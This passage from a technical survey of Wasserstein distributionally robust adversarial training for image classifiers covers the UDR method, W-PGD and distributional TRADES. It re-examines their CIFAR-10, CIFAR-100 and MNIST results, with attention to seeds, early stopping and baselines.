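$$\hat c_X(x',x)=\begin{cases}c_X(x',x) & \text{if } c_X(x',x)<\varepsilon,\\[4pt] \varepsilon+\dfrac{c_X(x',x)-\varepsilon}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Outside the ball, the smoothed cost has slope $1/\tau$, so it approaches the capped cost as the width $\tau$ shrinks to 0. Bui and colleagues set $\tau$ to twice the step size of the attack. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, this gives $\tau=4/255$, or about 0.016, so each unit of movement beyond the edge adds about 64 times as much to the cost as a unit inside.

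In the two-point example, where the losses rise by 3 and 1 per unit moved, this can make the adversary stronger than the pointwise one. Let the radius and the budget both be 1, and let $\tau=0.5$. Moving both points to the edge uses the whole budget and raises the mean loss by 2. Leaving the second point in place instead frees one unit of cost, which is enough to move the first point 0.5 beyond the edge. The losses then rise by 4.5 and 0, so the mean loss rises by 2.25. The dual gives the same value at $\lambda=1.5$.

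Giving up one unit of movement inside the ball allows $\tau$ units outside it. The exchange is worthwhile only if the loss rises more than $1/\tau$ times as fast at the point that leaves the ball as at the point that gives up movement, which in this example requires $\tau$ to be above one third. In the CIFAR-10 setting, the ratio must exceed 64. Such ratios can occur because the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero on images that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

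### One training step

Each iteration takes a batch of $N$ examples and attacks them with the current model and the current $\lambda$. The attack starts at a random point in the ball and repeats two moves $k$ times:

$$\begin{aligned}
x^{\text{inter}} &= x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'} g_\theta(x^t,x,y),\\
x^{t+1} &= x^{\text{inter}}-\eta\lambda\,\nabla_{x'}\hat c_X(x^{\text{inter}},x).
\end{aligned}$$

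The first move is a PGD step of size $\eta$ without the projection. The second pulls the result back towards the clean input. For CIFAR-10, the pull uses half the squared Euclidean distance as its cost, and the gradient of that cost is simply the displacement from $x$. Inside the ball, the second move therefore removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the displacement:

$$x^{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x^{\text{inter}}+\eta\lambda\,x .$$

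Outside the ball, the fraction is $\eta\lambda/\tau$, which equals $\lambda/2$ when $\tau=2\eta$. After the last step, the algorithm clips the pixel values to $[0,1]$ to produce the perturbed example $x^a$.

A single gradient step on $g_\theta-\lambda\hat c_X$ would be closer to the stated objective, but the gradients of its two terms differ greatly in size. On MNIST handwritten digits, Bui and colleagues found loss gradients within ±0.0005 and cost gradients within ±0.3. The cost gradient would dominate a joint step and pull the examples back to their starting points, leaving only weak attacks to train on.

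Next, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda-\eta_\lambda\Big(\varepsilon-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat c_X(x_i^a,x_i)\Big).$$

The bracket is the derivative of the dual objective with respect to $\lambda$ at the current perturbed examples, so the update is gradient descent on $\lambda$ with learning rate $\eta_\lambda$. If the average distance moved is less than $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ falls and examples in the next batch can move farther; if it is greater, $\lambda$ rises. The update measures distance by the largest pixel change, even where the pull uses the Euclidean distance.

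Finally, an ordinary gradient step on the weights lowers the average of $g_\theta(x^a,x,y)$ over the batch.

### What a shared multiplier can coordinate

The penalty method of Sinha and colleagues keeps $\lambda$ fixed throughout training. Bui and colleagues argue that such a method, like PGD training, uses only local information about each example, whereas a $\lambda$ that responds to the batch average also carries global information. If earlier images moved far, $\lambda$ is larger and the attack on the next image faces a larger penalty for moving it. But $\lambda$ is the only link between examples, and it is a single number, so for a given model, fixing it in advance at its learned value would produce the same perturbations.

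In the exact dual, a single $\lambda$ can move different examples by different distances, because each perturbation depends on how much the example's loss rises relative to the penalty. The UDR attack discards most of this information by taking the sign of the loss gradient. In the two-point example, the gradients are 3 and 1, but their signs are the same, so each gradient step moves both points by $\eta$. The penalty's pull back toward the clean point depends only on distance, so if both points start with the same displacement, they finish equally far from their clean positions. Changing $\lambda$ changes both distances equally.

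As written, the algorithm mainly adapts a radius that all examples share and does little to divide a budget among them. Examples can still move by different amounts if the gradient is exactly zero for some of them or if its sign keeps changing between steps.

An experiment on synthetic data does show the behaviour expected of a distributional adversary. The data form three clusters on a plane, with centres 4 units apart on a line. The first cluster is one class, with 10% of the data, and the other two are the second class. With a training radius of 1, UDR-PGD moved points near the decision boundary outside the ball and moved those in the farthest cluster only slightly. The trained model was 82.6% accurate under attack, against 74.5% for PGD-AT. But the test attack had a radius of 2, and only UDR-PGD could train on points more than 1 away from the originals, which alone would give it some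 advantage.

### A multiplier that tends to zero

Bui and colleagues report that $\lambda$ converges to 0 whatever its starting value. The equivalence theorem implies this for the capped cost, because the average cost can never exceed $\varepsilon$ and so the update can only lower $\lambda$. For the smoothed cost, $\lambda$ should not be 0, because without a penalty the worst input may be a picture of something else, at a cost far above $\varepsilon$. An exact solver would then raise $\lambda$ again.

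They explain the fall by observing that the average distance from the clean inputs generally stays below $\varepsilon$. Their own measurements on CIFAR-10 do not fit this explanation:

| Attack | Mean pixel change | Mean of the largest change per image | Pixels within 0.9ε | Within ε | Within 1.1ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0270 | 0.031 | 19.7% | 100% | 100% |
| UDR-PGD, epoch 0 | 0.0278 | 0.031 | 18.9% | 100% | 100% |
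| UDR-PGD, epoch 200 | 0.0301 | 0.034 | 19.5% | 22.1% | 100% |

The radius $\varepsilon$ was 0.031. By epoch 200 the largest change per image averaged 0.034, which has a smoothed cost of about 0.2, over six times $\varepsilon$, so the update should have been raising $\lambda$. The plot in which $\lambda$ reaches 0 is from the synthetic experiments, so $\lambda$ may have behaved differently on images.

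The last column of the table is also hard to reconcile with a zero multiplier, because every pixel stayed within 1.1 times $\varepsilon$ of its clean value. With $\lambda=0$, only the number of steps limits the attack. A pixel can start up to 8/255 from its clean value and take ten steps of 2/255, so it can end up 28/255 away, or 3.5 times $\varepsilon$.

A positive multiplier could account for this. If the pull acts on each pixel separately and $\tau=2\eta$, a pixel that has left the ball and is always pushed in the same direction by the attack settles at a distance of $\eta(2/\lambda-1)$. That distance is $1.1\varepsilon$ when $\lambda$ is about 0.37. A projection that the published algorithm omits would have the same effect. The paper mentions no such projection, and neither does the restatement of the UDR attack in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally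 Robust Optimization*, so it is unclear what bounded the perturbations in the experiments.

Almost every image must also have reached nearly the same maximum change, because no pixel changed by more than $1.1\varepsilon$ (about 0.034) and the largest change per image averaged 0.034. The final perturbations look much like ordinary PGD perturbations that are 10% larger.

### Robust accuracy in the 2022 experiments

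The main comparison was between each UDR method and its standard counterpart on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack ran on 1,000 test images for ResNet-18 and on all 10,000 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. AWP is adversarial weight perturbation, here added to PGD-AT.

| Network | Base method | Clean, standard | Clean, UDR | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, UDR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 86.4 | 86.4 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 2.3 |
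| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 80.8 | 84.4 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 81.9 | 80.1 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-AT | 84.93 | 84.60 | 52.12 | 52.98 | 0.86 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 85.70 | 84.93 | 53.82 | 54.45 | 0.63 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.57 | 85.51 | 53.91 | 54.40 | 0.49 |

All six gains are positive, which is some evidence of an improvement, but most are small. On 1,000 images, the gain for TRADES is eight more images classified correctly. If two models disagreed on a tenth of the images, the choice of test images alone would give the difference a standard error of one point, more than the gains for TRADES and MART. On the full test set, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, so the WideResNet comparisons are more precise even though the gains are smaller.

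UDR's gains on CIFAR-100 depend on the radius. At the small radius of 0.01, UDR raised AutoAttack accuracy from 39.3% to 41.9% for PGD-AT, from 46.7% to 47.8% for TRADES and from 44.8% to 48.5% for MART. At 8/255, the standard radius for CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a PGD attack by 3.7 points for PGD-AT but by only 0.5 for TRADES and 0.3 for MART.

The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack gave larger differences. It has no fixed radius and searches for a misclassified image while keeping the Euclidean size of the change small. On WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under the weakest version tested rose from 40.85% to 47.31% for PGD-AT, from 47.65% to 49.14% for TRADES and from 49.91% to 54.44% with weight perturbation. The same models gained less than a point under AutoAttack, so the C&W gains do not show that they resist the standard pointwise adversary much better. The gains may reflect robustness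 to changes outside the training ball.

The differences are most striking on MNIST, where the models were trained with a radius of 0.3 and tested against PGD attacks with radii up to 0.425. At 0.35, PGD-AT was 21.1% accurate and UDR-PGD was 90.1% accurate. At 0.4, accuracy was 0.6% for TRADES and 94.5% for UDR-TRADES, and 0.2% for MART and 88.8% for UDR-MART. Bui and colleagues present this as evidence that UDR generalises better to attacks it was not trained on.

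But the MNIST version of the algorithm hardly restrains the training attack. Its pull uses the largest pixel change as the cost, which has a nonzero gradient at only one pixel, so each step pulls back just one of the image's 784 pixels. The attack takes 40 steps of size 0.01, so a pixel that starts at its clean value can move by 0.4, and one that starts at the edge of the ball can end up 0.7 from its clean value. On this reading, the UDR models trained on perturbations as large as those in the test, while the standard models trained on none above 0.3.

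A fair comparison would also include standard models trained at 0.4, which these experiments lack. The results beyond 0.3 rely on PGD attacks alone. At the training radius, AutoAttack lowers UDR-PGD's accuracy from 94.3% to 90.0%, so the accuracies at larger radii may be too high.

### Scores for a fixed penalty

Bui and colleagues also tested the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues, which they say did not reach reasonable performance. In their main comparison, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.8% on CIFAR-10, 21.3% on CIFAR-100 and 4.5% on MNIST. They matched the original MNIST results with the original small network, but found the method much less effective with larger networks.

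The CIFAR-10 figure depends heavily on the chosen penalty:

| Fixed λ | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.9 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 86.7 | 33.9 | 32.6 |
| 0.5 | 83.7 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| 0.25 | 79.4 | 45.4 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.6 | 47.5 | 45.2 |
| 0.05 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 43.4 |

The main comparison uses $\lambda=0.5$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the method scores 45.2% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 44.8% of UDR-PGD. A fixed penalty can thus produce a robust model, though this one's clean accuracy is almost 15 points below that of UDR-PGD. TRADES does better than this model on both measures, with 80.8% clean accuracy and 49.1% under AutoAttack.

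The weak results at the top of the table have a simple cause. Sinha and colleagues' guarantees require a $\lambda$ large enough to make the inner problem concave, and Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, point out that a penalty of that size pulls the perturbed examples so close to the originals that training becomes nearly ordinary. (Their own comparison of Wasserstein methods does not include UDR.)

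### Whether a larger radius explains the gains

Since the trained UDR adversary went outside the ball, the simplest explanation for the gains is that the model trained against slightly stronger attacks. Bui and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by retraining PGD-AT at radii of 0.034, which UDR-PGD had reached, and 0.037. They then attacked all the models with PGD at six radii from 8/255 to 20/255.

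| Training | Accuracy at 8/255 | At 12/255 | At 20/255 | Average gain over six radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 0.031 | 46.0 | 23.7 | 3.6 | – |
| PGD-AT, 0.034 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 3.7 | 0.75 |
| PGD-AT, 0.037 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 3.8 | −0.07 |
| UDR-PGD | 48.9 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 3.08 |

At face value, the larger radius explains about a quarter of the gain. Neither a fixed radius of 16/255 nor schedules that gradually raised or lowered the radius between 8/255 and 16/255 outperformed UDR-PGD.

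This is the paper's best evidence that the soft penalty has an effect of its own, but it is weaker than it looks because each row appears to come from a single training run. Accuracy at 8/255 rises by 0.7 points with the first increase in training radius and falls by 1.8 points with the second, although both increases are equally small. Noise between runs would be an obvious explanation.

The effect of $\tau$ suggests that letting the adversary leave the ball matters. When $\tau$ is very small, the smoothed cost is almost the capped one, and the authors found hardly any improvement. When $\tau$ is too large, clean accuracy drops, reaching 68.7% at $\tau=1$. At intermediate values, the adversary can go beyond the edge, but not far.

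### Seeds, early stopping and baselines

Bui and colleagues report one number per model, with no spread over random seeds, and do not mention early stopping. Early stopping matters because adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on the test set starts to fall after the learning rate first drops. A method that overfits slightly less will look better in the last epoch even if its best checkpoint is no better.

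The ResNet-18 baselines seem to have suffered from this. Training ran for 200 epochs, with the last learning rate drop at epoch 100, and PGD-AT ended at 46.0% under PGD. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation*, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT, also for 200 epochs, peaked at 52.9% and finished at 45.2%. The attack there had fewer steps, but that can't explain the gap between 46.0% and 52.9%.

The WideResNet baselines are stronger. PGD-AT reached 55.04% under a 100-step PGD attack, while *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reports 54.20% for an early-stopped model of the same architecture. UDR's AutoAttack gain falls from 2.3 points on ResNet-18 to 0.86 on WideResNet. The stopping time may not be the only cause, since the networks also differ, but a drop would be expected if part of the ResNet-18 gain came from reduced overfitting.

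The claim to have beaten the best methods of the time is also questionable. The paper reports that UDR-TRADES and UDR with weight perturbation outperform recent entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and lists four of those entries, with AutoAttack accuracies between 52.86% and 53.51%. But according to a footnote, RobustBench lists TRADES with weight perturbation at 56.17%, which is 1.7 points above the best UDR model. Bui and colleagues say that this figure "might not be used as a reference" but give no reason. They did not train a UDR version of that combination, so the comparison doesn't show whether UDR would improve it.

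### An independent rerun

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* supplies much of what the original experiments lack. It reran UDR-PGD (which it calls UDR-AT) and UDR-TRADES as baselines for a new method, with three seeds each, and recorded results at the final checkpoint and at the one with the highest robust test accuracy. All the figures below are accuracies under a ten-step PGD attack with radius 8/255, with the spread over seeds.

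| Data and network | Method | Final, standard | Final, UDR | Best, standard | Best, UDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 45.16 ± 0.19 | 46.60 ± 0.27 | 52.91 ± 0.11 | 53.23 ± 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD-AT | 48.81 ± 0.49 | 49.01 ± 0.13 | 55.64 ± 0.07 | 55.82 ± 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 21.87 ± 0.20 | 22.07 ± 0.12 | 29.37 ± 0.20 | 29.35 ± 0.02 |
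| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 51.07 ± 0.18 | 51.16 ± 0.53 | 53.54 ± 0.17 | 53.64 ± 0.15 |

Only the first row shows a clear gain, which is 1.44 points at the end of training and shrinks to 0.32 at the best checkpoint. Stopping PGD-AT early adds 7.75 points, so on this network the choice of checkpoint matters far more than the choice between PGD-AT and UDR. For TRADES the difference is about 0.1 at either checkpoint. In the original experiments, clean accuracy was 80.8% with TRADES and 84.4% with UDR-TRADES, but here the two are nearly equal, at 82.69% and 82.74%.

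UDR-PGD led PGD-AT by somewhat more when the training and test radii were both larger. Its best checkpoint was ahead of PGD-AT's by 0.44 points at 6/255, 0.88 at 10/255 and 0.90 at 12/255, with seed spreads of up to 0.55 at the two larger radii.

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, PGD-AT on ResNet-18 scored 41.62% and UDR-PGD scored 42.81%, a gain of 1.2 points, compared with the 2.3 that Bui and colleagues found. The scores match the pattern of the final checkpoints, so overfitting affects them too. The gain shrank to 0.5 points at a radius of 6/255, and at 4/255 UDR-PGD scored 0.26 points lower than PGD-AT, a difference about as large as the spread over seeds. UDR-PGD took 12% longer to train.

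The rerun also allows a second check on the effect of the radius, because it trained both methods at 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255 and then tested all the models at 8/255:

| Training radius | PGD-AT, clean | PGD-AT, AutoAttack | UDR-PGD, clean | UDR-PGD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.80 | 41.62 | 83.87 | 42.81 |
| 10/255 | 82.32 | 43.17 | 81.49 | 43.85 |
| 12/255 | 79.55 | 44.48 | 78.67 | 45.47 |

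Here, increasing the radius to 10/255 raises PGD-AT to 43.17%, above UDR-PGD trained at 8/255, though at a lower clean accuracy. This contradicts Bui and colleagues' finding that PGD-AT gains nothing from a radius of 0.037, slightly less than 10/255.

UDR-PGD has lower clean accuracy than PGD-AT in every row, so part of its gain comes from the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Interpolating between the first two PGD-AT models to match the clean accuracy of the first UDR model gives an AutoAttack accuracy of about 42.2%, 0.6 points below that UDR model's. The same calculation for the UDR model trained at 10/255 leaves a difference of 0.3 points, smaller than that model's spread of 0.57 across seeds. The learned penalty may therefore add around half a point of robust accuracy beyond what a larger fixed radius gives, but these models would have gained several points from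 stopping training earlier.

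## Small-budget expansions and a distributional form of TRADES

The UDR algorithm has to learn a multiplier $\lambda$ that matches its budget, and it is unclear from the published measurements whether it does. Bai and colleagues avoid the multiplier by calculating how fast the worst-case loss starts to rise as the budget grows from zero. This rate depends only on the gradients of the loss with respect to the inputs. PGD is a special case, and in 2025 the same group used another case to train classifiers.

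### The sensitivity formula

Suppose that the ground cost is the $p$-th power of a norm, $\|x'-x\|^p$, and write the budget as $\rho=\delta^p$. The adversary may then choose any perturbations for which the average of $\|x'-x\|^p$ is at most $\delta^p$. For $p=2$ this limits the root-mean-square distance moved, and for $p=\infty$ the largest distance. Let $V(\delta)$ be the highest expected loss the adversary can reach, with labels fixed. Then

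$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+o(\delta),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big\|\nabla_x \ell_\theta(x,y)\big\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The clean loss is $V(0)$, and $o(\delta)$ is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with $\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks. The dual norm of a gradient $g$ is

$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le 1}\langle g,v\rangle,$$

the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance. If distance means the largest change to any pixel, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because every pixel can move at once. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

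The formula comes from *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020), which proves it for $1<p<\infty$ and applies it to problems as different as option pricing and linear regression. It can fail at $p=1$, where the budget limits the average distance that examples move. Moving every example slightly gives the same average as moving one in a thousand a thousand times as far, so a steep rise in loss far from the data can matter however small the budget is. At $p=2$ the budget limits the average squared distance, which is a thousand times larger for the long move.

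### The attack that attains the increase

Bartl and colleagues model the adversary as adding a random shift $Z$ to the input, with $\mathbb{E}\|Z\|^p\le\delta^p$. A small shift changes the loss by about $\langle g,Z\rangle$, where $g=\nabla_x\ell_\theta(x,y)$. The adversary chooses a direction and a length $r$ for each example.

The direction is easy. Among shifts of length $r$, the largest possible gain is $r\|g\|_*$, and we can write $v(g)$ for a direction of unit length that reaches it. The lengths then have to maximise $\mathbb{E}[r\|g\|_*]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[r^p]\le\delta^p$. By Hölder's inequality,

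$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|g\|_*\big]\;\le\;\big(\mathbb{E}[r^p]\big)^{1/p}\big(\mathbb{E}\|g\|_*^q\big)^{1/q}\;\le\;\delta\,\Upsilon .$$

Equality requires $r^p$ to be proportional to $\|g\|_*^q$ and the whole budget to be used, which fixes the attack:

$$x'=x+\delta\,v(g)\left(\frac{\|g\|_*}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}.$$

*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies the attack to neural networks that hedge financial risks. Its algorithm builds on the same split and updates each sample's budget and direction separately.

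$\Upsilon$ is the only part of the attack that depends on more than one example, so it plays the role of the shared multiplier $\lambda$. For small budgets the optimal $\lambda$ is about $\Upsilon/(p\,\delta^{p-1})$, the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with $\rho$. Bai and colleagues object to fixing $\lambda$ because a given value may be optimal for some budget but not for the one the user wants. The expansion avoids this problem because it starts from $\delta$.

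It also suggests a way to train without an adversary, by minimising $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\theta]+\delta\Upsilon$, which penalises large input gradients. Bai and colleagues wrote out an algorithm for this in 2023 but did not test it.

### FGSM and PGD

At $p=\infty$, $q$ is 1 and the exponent $q-1$ is 0, so every example moves the same distance whatever its gradient. With the maximum norm, the best direction moves each pixel by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. The attack becomes

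$$x'=x+\delta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell_\theta(x,y),$$

which is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015.

Bartl and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it excludes $p=\infty$ and requires the norm applied to the gradient to be strictly convex, which a sum of absolute values is not. But at $p=\infty$ each example has its own ball, so a first-order Taylor expansion of a differentiable loss gives the result directly.

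The repeated attack, which Bai and colleagues call W-PGD, recomputes the gradients and $\Upsilon$ at every step:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_\delta\left(x^t+\alpha\,v(g^t)\left(\frac{\|g^t\|_*}{\Upsilon^t}\right)^{q-1}\right).$$

For $p=\infty$ and the maximum norm, this is the PGD step with radius $\delta$, provided the projection returns each image to its own ball. For finite $p$, the projection multiplies all displacements by a common factor to bring their average back within the budget. (The printed formula would also stretch displacements that are already within the budget, presumably by mistake, since the first step would then use all of it.)

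Measuring the exact Wasserstein distance would require finding the pairing of clean and perturbed images with the smallest overall distance. Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own perturbed version to save time. This can only overstate the Wasserstein distance, so the attack stays within its budget.

### How the budget is divided

In the earlier two-point example, the losses rise by 3 and 1 per unit moved. With $p=2$ and $\delta=1$,

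$$\Upsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12(3^2+1^2)}=\sqrt5\approx 2.24 .$$

The points move by $3/\sqrt5\approx1.34$ and $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, and the mean of the squared distances is 1, as required. The losses rise by 4.02 and 0.45, so the mean loss rises by 2.24, which is $\delta\Upsilon$. The formula is exact here because both losses are linear.

| Order $p$ | Move of first point | Move of second point | Rise in mean loss |
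|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| 1.5 | 1.55 | 0.17 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The order $p$ therefore controls how unevenly the adversary perturbs the examples. At $p=2$, the adversary moves each example a distance proportional to the size of its gradient, whereas the UDR attack ignores the gradient's size.

### A loss that suits a distributional attack

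Giving the largest perturbations to the images with the largest gradients is a poor strategy if the loss is cross-entropy. Its gradient tends to be large where the model gives the true class little probability, so the adversary uses much of its budget on images that the model already misclassifies.

Bai and colleagues replace it with the rectified difference of logits ratio, or ReDLR. Logits are a network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the true class and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ the three largest logits. Then

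$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(z,y)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} & \text{if the true class has the largest logit,}\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the true class has a logit of 5 and the other classes have logits of 2 and 1, the loss is −0.75. Raising the 2 to 4.8 brings the loss to −0.05, and the loss stays at 0 once another class's logit exceeds the true class's. A misclassified image has no gradient, so it takes no further steps. For $p=2$, the mean squared step length over the whole data set is fixed at $\alpha^2$, so once half the images are misclassified, the typical step for the rest is about 1.4 times as long. Repeated steps therefore use more of the budget on images that are hard to push over the boundary, which a single step cannot do.

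The strength of a W-PGD attack depends heavily on the loss it uses. Averaged over leading RobustBench models with $\delta=8/255$, accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack. Under order-2 W-PGD, it was 79.00% with the unrectified ratio, 61.32% with cross-entropy and 45.46% with ReDLR. An order-2 adversary can apply every perturbation available to a pointwise one, so the two accuracies above AutoAttack's reflect weak attacks rather than robust models.

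### How small the budget must be

The theorem gives no range of $\delta$ over which the remainder is negligible. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives the next term. For an expected loss it is

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[T^\top\,\nabla_x^2\ell_\theta\;T\big],$$

where $T$ is the first-order perturbation divided by $\delta$. If the loss curves upwards along the attack, the linear formula underestimates the damage. The proof requires a data distribution without point masses and, for an expected loss, is guaranteed to apply when the loss is strongly concave. A finite training set has only point masses and neural network losses are not concave in general, so the term is a guide here and not a guarantee. In a low-dimensional numerical example, Sauldubois found that the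 linear approximation was far off beyond a radius of 0.25, while the second-order one remained close.

For image classifiers the linear range is short. Bai and colleagues used the expansion to estimate a lower bound on the share of clean accuracy that survives an attack:

$$1-\frac{\delta\,\Upsilon}{W-V(0)},$$

where $W$ is the mean loss on misclassified images. The estimate takes about half a second for 100 images on a ResNet-18, against 175 seconds for AutoAttack. But at the standard pointwise radius of 8/255, some models had a supposed lower bound above the share that AutoAttack measured. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the expansion, because 8/255 is outside the linear range for most of the networks and the formula underestimates their loss. With ReDLR and an order-2 budget the curve bends the other way, and the formula overestimates the loss.

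One rule of thumb is to compare the one-step estimate with the result of a five-step attack and to trust the expansion only if the two are close. A multi-step attack can still work at larger budgets because it recomputes the gradients at each step, but the theorem no longer shows that its result is near the worst case.

### TRADES with an order-2 constraint

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, put this attack inside TRADES. They keep its two terms but replace the fixed ball with a limit on the mean squared perturbation:

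$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y)\big]+\beta\sup_{\pi:\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x'-x\|_\infty^2\le\delta^2}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(h_\theta(x),h_\theta(x'))\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a joint distribution of clean and perturbed inputs, as in the duplicated-example construction of Bui and colleagues.

The KL penalty of standard TRADES would not work with the first-order attack, because the penalty's gradient is zero at every clean image, which makes $\Upsilon$ zero. The penalty grows with the square of the perturbation, so a first-order expansion provides neither a direction nor a way to divide the budget.

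Bai and colleagues use ReDLR for the attack because it had proved the strongest loss for distributional attacks. It also has a useful gradient at clean images. ReDLR is unsuitable for training because it is flat on misclassified images, which are the most important ones to learn from. They therefore train the weights on cross-entropy in both terms, with $\beta=6$. As with MART, the attack does not maximise the loss that training reduces, so the method does not exactly solve the min-max problem above.

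Another difficulty is that $\Upsilon$ and the projection depend on the whole training set, and both change whenever the weights do. The algorithm, W-PGD-Budget, approximates them batch by batch:

1. Sample a tenth of the training set, compute an estimate $\hat\Upsilon$ from its gradients, and update $\Upsilon\leftarrow\Upsilon+\eta(\hat\Upsilon-\Upsilon)$.
2. Draw a batch $B$, compute the same quantity $\Upsilon_B$ for it, and give it the budget $\delta_B=\delta\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$.
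3. Run 20 steps of W-PGD on the batch with that budget.
4. Take a gradient step on the weights.

If the weights stayed fixed and $\Upsilon$ were exact, the average of $\delta_B^2$ over equal batches would be $\delta^2$, so the batches together would stay within the overall budget. The sampling needs 4,000 gradients for each batch of 512 images, compared with about 10,000 for the attack itself.

The approximation also weakens the adversary by an amount that varies between models. On the original TRADES network, accuracy was 70.61% under the pointwise attack, 57.56% under full W-PGD and 63.99% under the batch version. The batch version therefore produced about half of full W-PGD's additional drop in accuracy on this network, and nearly all of it on one of the newer networks.

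### Fine-tuning results on RobustBench models

In principle, the objective could train a network from scratch. But users usually want pointwise robustness as well, and Bai and colleagues expected that to require a third term with its own weight and much more computation. They instead started with models that already resist pointwise attacks and trained them briefly to add distributional robustness.

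Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network and a 2024 model by Chen and Lee were originally trained only on CIFAR-10. A 2020 model by Gowal, Qin and colleagues also used external images, and 2023 models by Cui, Tian and colleagues and by Wang, Pang and colleagues each used 20 million synthetic images. Fine-tuning lasted up to 20 epochs on 40,000 of the original training images, with $\delta=8/255$. They either reset the last layer and trained only that layer, or added slight noise to all the weights and trained the whole network.

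The table gives percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning for the best configuration of each model. Both attacks ran for 20 steps; the pointwise attack used cross-entropy and the order-2 attack used ReDLR.

| Model | Clean | Pointwise | Order-2 | Change in order-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 | +7.54 |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 | +9.66 |
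| Gowal, Qin and colleagues | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 | +1.15 |
| Cui, Tian and colleagues | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 | +4.86 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 | +3.79 |

Distributional accuracy rose for all five models, most of all for the two trained only on CIFAR-10, which also gained two to three points of pointwise accuracy. The other three lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points of pointwise accuracy, so the paper's claim that fine-tuning maintains pointwise robustness holds for only two of the five. Clean accuracy fell for every model. The Gowal model had the worst trade-off, losing 3.6 points of clean accuracy and 3.1 of pointwise accuracy while gaining 1.2 points of distributional accuracy. Bai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the original images alone harms models trained on much larger data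 sets.

No single recipe worked for every model. Training only the last layer was best for the two models that had used synthetic images, but it lowered the distributional accuracy of the TRADES network in all four settings tried. Training every layer of the two synthetic-image models at the higher learning rate cut their clean accuracy from 92% to between 58% and 66%. The table reports only the best of eight configurations for each model and doesn't show variation across seeds, so it probably overstates the smaller gains.

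The experiments also lack a control in which the same models receive 20 more epochs of ordinary TRADES. Without it, they can't show that the order-2 constraint caused the pointwise gains, which might have come from extra training or from the larger perturbations of some images. The distributional gains of five to ten points are harder to explain in these ways, but Bai and colleagues measured them with the same family of attack and the same attack loss as in training. A stricter test would use an attack that was not used in training, such as one of the newer ones in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025).

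## Entropic and Sinkhorn objectives

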